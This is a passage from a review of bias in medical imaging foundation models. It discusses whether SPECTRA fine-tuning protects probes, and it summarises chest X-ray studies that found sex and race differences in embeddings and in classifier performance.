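
It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning protects a probe trained on skewed data. Neither paper reports the direct test, in which the centre predicts the class more and more strongly. Even a good result would leave some doubt about the cause, because SPECTRA pushes embeddings of different tissue apart as well as pulling embeddings of the same tissue together.

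### Chest X-rays and patient groups

In chest X-rays, researchers have mostly studied patient groups rather than hospitals. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a pretrained chest X-ray model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, using 127,118 images from 42,884 patients. They reduced its embeddings to a few directions and tested whether the distributions along those directions differed by sex and race. Ten of 12 comparisons showed significant differences, compared with four of 12 for an ordinary network trained for the task.

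Classifiers built on the pretrained model also did worse for some groups. Compared with the average over all groups, performance at recognising X-rays with no finding was 6.8–7.8% lower for women, and performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients.

*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in models trained on X-rays and text. The models missed disease in groups such as Black women more often than radiologists did, and the models' embeddings contained substantial demographic information.

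These results show differences in both embeddings and accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about distance than the pathology results. A statistically significant difference between two distributions can be small, and an embedding can predict a patient's sex even if sex doesn't dominate the distances. Sex and race are also harder to treat as irrelevant than a scanner is. Anatomy differs between men and women, and groups can differ in how often they have a disease or how severe it is by the time of the X-ray, so removing every difference between groups could remove useful medical information.
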